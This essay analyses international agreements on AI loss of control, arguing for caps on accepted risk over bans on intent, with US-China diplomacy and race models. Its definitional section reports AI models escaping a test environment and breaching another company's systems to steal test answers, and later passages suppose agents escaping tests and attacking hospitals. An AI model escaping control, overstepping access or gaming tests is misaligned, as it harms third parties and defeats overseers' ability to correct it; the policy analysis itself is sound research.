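# Limiting accepted risk rather than intent in international agreements on losing control of AI

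## The argument: nobody intends the catastrophe, but some will risk it

Loss of control of AI is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system that has serious effects. The European Union and California both address this danger in their rules for AI developers, and some researchers and officials want an international agreement on it. In such an agreement, each country could promise not to lose control of its AI systems. The agreement could instead limit accepted risk, which is the largest probability of a bad outcome that a decision-maker will tolerate for a given gain. A risk cap is an upper limit, agreed between countries, on the probability of a stated outcome over a stated period or activity.

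A promise not to lose control of AI on purpose requires little of governments, because it is hard to name one that wants an AI nobody controls, but a cap on the risk they accept could require them to give up a great deal. Suppose two governments both dread losing control. One halts a project when its advisers put the chance of losing control at 1 in 10,000, while the other carries on at 1 in 20 because it thinks a rival is only months behind. Both could sign the promise in good faith.

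### What counts as losing control

Definitions of losing control of AI differ mostly over whether people could get control back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which seems to include a temporary loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

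Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control, found no common one, and proposed a scale instead. They rank cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). "Deviation" is harm too small or too brief to count as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction.

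A risk cap needs this kind of precision because a probability is meaningless until the outcome is defined. Small losses of control have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. That would probably count as a deviation. There is no comparable record for estimating the chance of a strict loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the severity of such scenarios. Two governments could therefore assess the same system in good faith and reach different estimates.

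The number also depends on what people do. The same report lists three conditions that would all have to be present for a severe loss of control: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that lets them do so. Developers and governments influence all three when they decide how fast to build, how long to test and where to deploy.

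### The argument in premises

The case for limiting risk rather than intent runs as follows.

1. No state gains from an AI system that nobody controls.
2. A state may gain from having powerful AI before its rival does, and it can get there sooner with weaker safeguards: shorter testing, thinner monitoring, earlier deployment.
3. Weaker safeguards raise the probability of losing control without making it certain.
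4. A ban on losing control, or on trying to, forbids something no state wants and leaves each state free to choose its own safeguards.

So the ban leaves the dangerous choice where it was.

The claim that no state gains from an uncontrolled AI is nearly true, but some individuals do want that outcome. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the next step in evolution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the ways in which people could lose control. A ban on intent would be useful against such people, though they are not governments. The claim is also weaker for milder outcomes. Although no state could benefit from extinction, one might well benefit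 overall from a contained accident that mostly hurt its rival.

The argument depends more on the claim that a state may gain by hurrying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects evidence that American officials believe this. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. The paper also cites the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, who have written of officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than falling behind a rival. There is less evidence of a race on China's side,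 and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental support. Participants in a race chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward and brought the finish closer, but they raised a participant's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe moves. Governments may behave differently from participants in an experiment, and these participants bore the risks they took themselves. A state that loses control of an AI would share the damage with everyone else, which should make the gamble more tempting.

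Some writers deny that hurrying pays at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the case that racing to superintelligence defeats itself. Such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and extremely fast growth is the condition under which its owner is most likely to lose control of it. Rational and well-informed states would then prefer mutual restraint, and what stands in their way is distrust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more conditional answer. If states think catastrophe costly enough, racing offers them no meaningful gain. If they fear a rival's head start more than they fear catastrophe, they race even while expecting ruin. In between, both would rather pause together, but each fears pausing alone. (The arithmetic of such races comes later.)

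This objection changes the remedy more than the argument. A government may take the risk because it believes in the gain, even if that belief is wrong. But if governments are mostly mistaken about the gain, better evidence could prevent some of the risk-taking that a risk cap would prevent, with less diplomatic difficulty.

### A version from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) later put the number of signatories above 1,300.

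The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not call for a slowdown now.

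*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the public comments that seventy signatories had left by the day of publication. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks coordination among American companies is feasible and perhaps straightforward, but sees an arms race with China as the larger threat. Zhao compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, saying its scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway, though the history is less simple. Zhao fears that governments and companies will likewise take "terribly excessive safety risks in the name of this international arms race", which could lead to the destruction of key infrastructure or the general disempowerment of humanity.

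In Zhao's account, nobody intends the harms. They are side effects of deploying systems without due safeguards, and the fault lies in how much risk someone accepts. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, said that competition rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and "accept the most risk". Another OpenAI signatory, Dylan Moore, supported the tools but added that the United States should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advance.

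Zhao's contrast between companies and countries matters because much of the coverage concerned companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described laboratories, none of which could risk slowing down alone. But American laboratories share a government that could impose the same rule on all of them at once. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so any limit on the risk they accept has to come from an agreement between them. The comments are opinions from people who build AI, so they are better evidence about pressure inside companies than about how much risk any government would run.

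### Four kinds of rule

An example helps show what such an agreement could forbid. Suppose a government approves a project that its own advisers give a 5% chance of ending in a severe loss of control. The government does not want that outcome and expects to avoid it.

An intent-based prohibition would not cover this government, because only someone who aims at the forbidden result or purpose can break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 works largely this way. Under Article I, as set out on the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*,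 calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. The same culture of bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. Inspectors can examine type and quantity, and a tonne of anthrax is hard to explain as vaccine research. But a vaccine laboratory with leaky containment does not breach Article I, however likely an escape may be. Purpose is also hard to check. The convention has no verification regime, and a later effort to negotiate one failed to produce even a draft treaty.

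Under an outcome-based prohibition, by contrast, purpose is irrelevant, and there is no breach until the harm happens. The 1941 award in the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada includes a rule of this sort. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia were drifting into Washington State, and the tribunal held that the smelter must refrain from causing any damage there. The rule made sense for fumes because the damage was limited and both countries would still exist afterwards to settle compensation.

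After a severe loss of control, other states may no longer be able to punish the one responsible. Let *p* be the probability of losing control, *H* the harm to the state itself if it does, *F* the penalty other states would impose, and *s* the probability that anyone is left in a position to impose it. Without a rule, the expected harm to the state from taking the risk is *p* × *H*. With a rule that penalizes the outcome, it is *p* × (*H* + *s* × *F*). If *p* is 5%, *H* is 1,000, *F* is 100 and *s* is one in ten, the rule raises the expected harm from 50 to 50.5. The rule would then change the decision only of a government whose expected gain lies between those two figures. If nobody would survive to enforce the rule, it would change no decisions.

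The result is very different for a minor accident abroad. If *p* and *F* stay the same, but the accident costs the responsible state only 10 and leaves everyone able to enforce the rule, then the rule raises that state's expected cost from 0.5 to 5.5. Outcome rules can therefore deter small losses of control fairly well, but they fail to deter the catastrophe that people most want to prevent.

They also give no warning. The government in the example has a 95% chance of never breaking the rule, and would then appear fully compliant. If states took ten such independent gambles, the chance that at least one went wrong would be about 40%.

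Rules on conduct avoid the wait because they forbid an act whatever the actor wants and whatever follows. For example, a state that tests a nuclear bomb in the air breaks the 1963 treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, even if the fallout harms no one. For AI, a conduct rule might forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power. That would be a proxy limit, a limit on something measurable that stands in for a limit on risk. The government in the example would break the rule only if its training runs exceeded that amount. The rule would therefore allow a dangerous project that used little computing power and forbid a safe one that used a lot.

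When the International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, wrote its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, it considered listing the activities they would cover but decided against it. Any list would probably be incomplete and would quickly become outdated as technology changed. The risk from most activities also depends on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation.

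So the commission's articles apply to activities that international law does not otherwise prohibit but that carry a risk of significant harm to other countries. The definition of that risk runs from a high probability of significant harm to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and depends on the combined effect of probability and magnitude. The commission gave no formula for combining them, but if the two are simply multiplied, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people counts the same as the certain death of eight million. On any plausible reading, a 5% chance of a disaster across borders is well inside the definition, and the state's duties begin before anything has gone wrong. Those duties apply even if a government underestimates the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known.

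The articles have gaps as a model for AI. They cover only harm that arises through physical consequences, and lawyers could argue over whether an AI system's attack on foreign computers qualifies. They set no numerical limit, and they give the countries at risk a right to be consulted but no veto. They are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju, the commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly "took note" of them. The United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the draft articles.

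### Recklessness and due diligence

The law already has a term, recklessness, for knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. A driver who speeds past a school to catch a train does not want to hit a child, but is reckless even if the street turns out to be empty. The idea fits Zhao's worry closely, but the condition about a good enough reason causes trouble between states, because each government in a race can cite the other as its reason for taking the risk.

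Due diligence concerns the care someone takes, regardless of their intent. For a state, it means making reasonable efforts to identify an activity's dangers and taking suitable measures against them in time. Whether an accident happens does not settle whether the state was diligent. After chemicals from the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry, and nobody had to show that it had meant to pollute the river.

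To explain how much care a state must take, the International Law Commission goes back to the *Alabama* case, a dispute over a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns. The United States wanted diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the subject, and the tribunal seems to have leaned towards the American view. The choice makes a large difference for AI, because a race in which all governments cut corners would lower a standard based on what governments ordinarily do, but not one based on the size of the danger.

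Even the stricter standard leaves a gap. The commission says that a state that cannot rule out significant harm must do its best to minimise the risk, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. A government could hire the best experts, test for a year, adopt every known safeguard and still face a 1 in 20 chance of losing control, because nobody knows how to lower it. It could then argue that it had been diligent and go ahead, whereas a risk cap of 1 in 10,000 would require it to stop.

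## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their presidents reached three understandings: on human control over nuclear weapons, on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and on human involvement in military decisions. None of them includes a limit on the level of risk either country may accept. They are still the best evidence of what the two governments are willing to promise about AI.

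### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same wording appears in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both documents also include a less specific statement about developing military AI cautiously.

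The clause records a shared view but does not commit either country to anything. If it were treated as a rule, it would forbid a country to let a machine decide on its own to launch. It would not cover an AI system that interprets radar data or recommends a response to a president who has ten minutes to choose. If such a system raised a false alarm and the president believed it and ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, so the country would have complied with the rule. The chance of a mistaken launch could therefore rise a good deal without any breach.

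The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was easy to keep. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing that control to AI (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The United States had already gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed it to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

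Agreeing to the Lima sentence may have been a slightly bigger concession for China. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document from Seoul with similar language about nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain what had changed, and said only that the two countries did not have this agreement at their summit a year earlier and now they did. The Seoul document covered much else in military AI, so China may have objected to another part of it, but the refusal is still a reason to doubt that China conceded nothing in Lima.

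A breach would be very hard to detect. Both countries keep their nuclear command systems secret, the forbidden feature would be software, and neither side offered inspections. The other government might learn of a breach only through espionage or after a launch.

### A dialogue and an incident channel, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Officials had discussed AI and trade the weekend before (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Both governments then published a few sentences about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange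 "in November 2026". Both texts also include a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The difference in names is a little confusing because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, while President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. The State Council's text and the announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both use "AI" throughout.

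Neither the dialogue nor the channel forbids anything. The talks take some of officials' time. Sending an alert could be a greater burden, because it would show a rival what a country's systems can do and where its safeguards failed, but the published texts don't require either country to send one. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel did not yet exist when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and even if it had, the published texts would not settle whether the United States had to alert China.

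Whether a government uses the channel will probably depend on what the incident reveals. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the computers of American hospitals, Beijing would want Washington to know quickly that this was an accident, since Washington might otherwise treat it as an attack. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the preparatory talks, describing the wider dialogue similarly, as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

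Now suppose an agent escapes inside an American military laboratory and no foreigner notices. Engineers recapture it after three days and discover that their safeguards are much weaker than they had believed. China could learn far more from this incident about how much risk the United States is accepting, but the US government would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Keeping it secret would not break any rule, and China would discover the secrecy only if it learned of the escape some other way.

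The September texts mention risks but do not estimate their size. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic had publicly put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown that month, and that Sam Altman had scaled back development at OpenAI. Neither government made a comparable sacrifice. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

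### Whether the dialogue met in November

The plans for November were more substantial than the September texts. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the aim was to reach a common view of the main risks, including agents that escape control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the governments would share and compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

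Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, proposed a bolder agenda in an article carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article, whose writer had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators, says the two sides should define "major risk" and agree on which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. It says they should also decide which incidents a country must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. Countries would then be obliged to report incidents through the channel. This would still not cap risk, because grading dangers by severity doesn't limit how likely a country may allow them to become.

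No public account of a separate session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. On 24 November, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for that month. Officials may have met privately around the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but they have not published any agreed definitions, reporting duties or testing methods.

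At a White House press conference after the trip, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). If the two governments write such rules, this would matter more than everything else they have agreed about AI. For now, the claim rests on one sentence from the American side, reported by a Russian state agency. A day or so earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

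### Military decisions, November 2026

The clearest result of Shenzhen concerns the armed forces, and it too comes from an American official's account. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same sentence he gave a narrower version, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Reuters (2026) reported both versions in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first would cover even a drone's choice of where to fly, while the second might cover only the start of a military campaign.

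The two governments do not appear to have issued a joint text. The Chinese wording on AI from that meeting, as given in a Caixin headline, is that both countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version and does not mention the military. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

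Bessent also said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He then said that the military understanding, that no major operation should start without a human involved, had "nothing to do with competition". On its face this supports the suspicion that states agree where they give up little by doing so, since an official promoting the deal described it as separate from the race and left the race unchanged. Reuters offers a kinder reading, in which Bessent meant that the safeguards would survive however fierce the competition became.

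But his remark is doubtful as a description of military AI. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because machines react faster than people, so a country that required a human to approve every strike could lose to an opponent that did not. The promise could also be interpreted so loosely that it would barely restrict a country. A commander might approve an operation at dawn and let machines select targets until dusk, and a human would still have been involved. How much a country gives up depends on what "involved" and "major" mean, and the Shenzhen understanding requires little mainly because nobody has defined either word in public.

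The vagueness also makes a breach hard to establish. After an attack, investigators might recover the weapons and some of their software, but they would struggle to prove that no officer had approved the operation, because the country responsible could always name one. The understanding also does not limit the chance of disaster, since a human can be involved in a reckless decision too.

The three understandings require little of either country. People who think states will never accept a demanding limit on AI would expect this, but so would people who think states will accept demanding limits after practising on easier ones. The understandings therefore give little reason to prefer one view over the other.

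The two governments agreed to nothing that would delay a model, and the American limits on chip sales to China stayed in place. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they attach to AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

These governments do make concessions to each other on other subjects, however. At the September talks Xi praised a new joint arrangement on trade, according to Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In a trade deal, each side gives something up and receives something it can count at the border. Under a risk cap, each side would receive the other's restraint, which is much harder to verify. The lack of AI agreements that require concessions may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of verification as to the concessions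 themselves.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners have asked governments to go much further. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning limits that no developer or state may cross, with robust enforcement. The appeal is not binding and demands almost nothing of its signatories, but verifying the agreement it proposes would require countries to let outsiders examine their most valuable technology. By early December 2026, no such agreement existed.

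The appeal's wording is closer to the language of risk than anything the United States and China have published. It aims to prevent "universally unacceptable risks" and calls for AI providers to be accountable to shared thresholds. But it does not set a threshold or specify how large a risk must be to be unacceptable. Governments could meet its demand entirely with rules on conduct, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, and still accept any risk of losing control of AI in ways those rules don't cover.

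The demand that limits be verifiable matters because signatories can easily evade looser wording. Suppose several governments and AI companies promised to let outsiders test new models where appropriate. Testing could delay a product, so keeping this promise could burden them more than any of the US-China understandings would. But a signatory that skipped a test could claim that testing had not been appropriate, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

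### The case for cheap first steps

Sullivan defended the Lima statement while conceding that it was easy. In the White House transcript, he told reporters that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. He saw a danger that two nuclear powers with strong AI programmes might be unable to agree on anything in these areas. Analysts made a similar case for the September summit in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), arguing that it produced no major breakthrough but that the working groups it created could help keep disputes from escalating. The United States and the Soviet Union had likewise agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents while their arms race continued.

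There is some evidence that the habit has taken hold. Sullivan had no assurance that the next administration would keep the Lima understanding, and he did not predict further steps, but two years later a president from the other party reached an understanding with Xi that extended the same principle from nuclear weapons to major military actions. The two governments have been slower to agree on shared terminology. They have not published a common name for the technology, let alone a definition of the outcome they want to avoid, and a risk cap requires that definition.

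The most useful result of an agreement that requires little of either country might be data. Yuyuan Tantian's article in Wallstreetcn points out that without reports there is no record of cases, so nobody can learn how the risk is changing. If both countries logged every escape from a test environment, including which safeguards failed and which one stopped it, then after a few hundred cases they could estimate how often an escape gets past each safeguard. This would not give them the probability of a permanent loss of control, which has never happened, but it would give them a basis for estimating it. The log would have to include embarrassing cases, though, which are the least likely to be reported voluntarily.

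Easy steps, such as setting up an incident channel, can also make governments more willing to risk an accident, because they make accidents less damaging. Suppose a government values the gain from a risky AI project at 50 and the harm from losing control at 1,000. It will accept a probability of losing control of up to 50/1,000, or 5%. A good incident channel might reduce the harm to 800, because an accident would no longer risk starting a war by mistake. The same government would then accept up to 50/800, or 6.25%. If it went to its limit both times, its own expected harm would stay at 50, but countries outside the arrangement, which may gain nothing from the channel, would face more accidents. Real governments do not calculate this neatly, and the channel might remove only a small part of the harm.

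In Caixin, Abiri takes a position between the sceptics and the defenders. He calls the September agreement a good first step, but points out that incident alerts work only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. Nothing the two countries have agreed so far would make a government hold back a model it wanted to release, but such a requirement could.

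## Why a race raises the risk each side accepts

A government that delays a dangerous AI model has to consider what its rival will release in the meantime. A short calculation shows how this concern can raise the risk both sides accept, even if they fear a disaster equally.

Suppose a government values winning the race safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. A disaster strikes everyone, no matter whose system causes it. The government values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the enmity between the two sides. At *e* = 0 the government does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

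The government can race and win, with a probability *p* of causing a disaster. That is worth 1 − *p*. Or it can stand aside while the rival wins with a project that carries its own risk, *q*. Standing aside is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*), because the rival's project may end in disaster and, even if it doesn't, the government has lost. Racing is therefore worth any risk *p* up to

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

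If *e* = 0.1 and the rival's project were perfectly safe, the government would accept a risk of up to 10% to avoid losing. The rival, facing a project with a 10% risk, would then accept up to 19%, and the first government, now facing 19%, would accept up to 27%. Each figure is higher than the last because standing aside has become more dangerous, not because either side has become more hostile or less afraid of disaster. The seventh figure is 52%, and the series continues to rise towards 100%.

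These figures are ceilings, so a government that would accept a 27% risk still prefers a project with a 5% risk if that project would also win. The rise in these ceilings assumes that each side runs the largest risk it would accept and that nobody can win safely. If a completely safe project would win half the time, the ceiling would start at 5% and level off at about 9%. A government with some hope of winning safely therefore has much less reason to accept a high risk.

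The size of *e* is a matter of judgment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described officials who would accept a 10% or greater risk of disaster rather than fall behind. Unless those officials also think the rival's project is dangerous, they must think a rival's victory would be at least a tenth as bad as the disaster. Someone who thought it a hundredth as bad would accept a 1% risk even if the rival's project were safe, which is still a hundred times a risk cap of 1 in 10,000.

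A cap on risk would have to apply to both sides, because reassuring a government about its rival would not be enough. If the rival truly kept its own risk to 1 in 10,000, the highest risk the government would accept would fall from 27% to about 10%. The government would no longer fear an accident by its rival, but it would still want to avoid losing the race.

### A leader and a laggard

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same payoffs in a fuller model, in which each team has some capability, reflecting its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its project avoids disaster. A team that is 0.2 behind in capability can therefore catch up by lowering its safety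 by 0.2.

Consider two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then just below *s* − *D* as well. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, because the laggard would undercut it above that level. If *D* is at least *e*, the leader can be fully safe.

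With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so a disaster is 60% likely. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it doesn't try to overtake.

The teams could reach this point in small steps. If both began at full safety, the laggard could cut its safety level to just under 0.8 and win. The leader would then need only a tiny cut to get back in front, the laggard would respond with another, and the cuts would continue. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect. It stops once the laggard would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. The leader is still ahead by then, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 60%.

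A longer lead or less enmity makes the outcome safer. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise safety to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses this version of the model to study a promise by AI developers to share extraordinary profits. Such a promise makes losing less bad, which lowers the enmity, *e*. It would probably lower *e* less for a government that mainly fears military defeat.

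### An agreement that both sides want and one would break

Armstrong and colleagues mention only briefly that teams might agree to leave the race, but the payoffs in their model let us work out what would happen if they did. The table uses the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Both fully safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
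| Laggard secretly cheats | about 0.4 | almost 0.8 | just over 20% |

Both sides gain a great deal from an agreement that holds them to full safety. The leader wins without danger, and the laggard loses to a safe project rather than a reckless one. But the laggard can do better still by cheating if *D* is less than *e*. It wins if it cuts its safety to just under 1 − *D*, and this is better for it than honest defeat when 1 − *D* is more than 1 − *e*.

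In this model, an agreement can reduce the risk only when the lead is smaller than the enmity, because otherwise the leader is fully safe without one. Under that same condition, the laggard would gain by breaking the agreement. The leader would gain nothing by breaking it because it wins anyway, though in practice each government may suspect that it is behind.

The laggard gains less by breaking a looser limit. If the agreement requires a safety level of at least *S*, the laggard gains *Se* − *D* by cheating. That is 0.3 when the agreement requires full safety, but 0.1 when it requires a safety level of 0.6, which allows a 40% chance of disaster. A penalty of 0.2 would therefore deter cheating on the looser agreement but not on the stricter one. Capping the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 is close to requiring full safety, so it would need nearly as much enforcement.

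Suppose the only penalty for cheating is that both sides start racing again if the leader discovers it in time. The laggard then gets 0.2, so it will cheat only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. For any lead and any limit stricter than the race's own outcome, this break-even chance equals *e*. Two governments that each thought the other's victory 90% as bad as a disaster would therefore have to catch at least nine violations in ten to deter cheating, which makes verification central to any cap.

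The leader could also compensate the laggard for complying. In the example, the leader gains 0.6 from the agreement, and giving the laggard a little over 0.3 would be enough to keep it from cheating. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact of roughly this kind, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, since a laggard that cheats stops receiving the discoveries. But if the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only when the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. And if the shared discoveries also help the laggard with the forbidden technology, they shrink *D* and so make cheating more attractive.

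### What the racers know, and how many there are

Teams in a race do not always know who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, the most capable team tends to win and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when *µ* is small, a less capable team can win by taking more risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

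| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In every case, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team then sees only a modest chance that a small cut in safety will decide the race, and the cut adds danger whenever the team would have won anyway. If the team knows it is level with a rival, it also knows that a small cut will decide the race.

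When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks but strong ones don't, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. That is unlikely when *µ* is large, and each added team makes it less likely, which is why the risk in the table falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. In the other two cases, adding teams never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That argument is much weaker now that companies release models every few months and rivals can test them.

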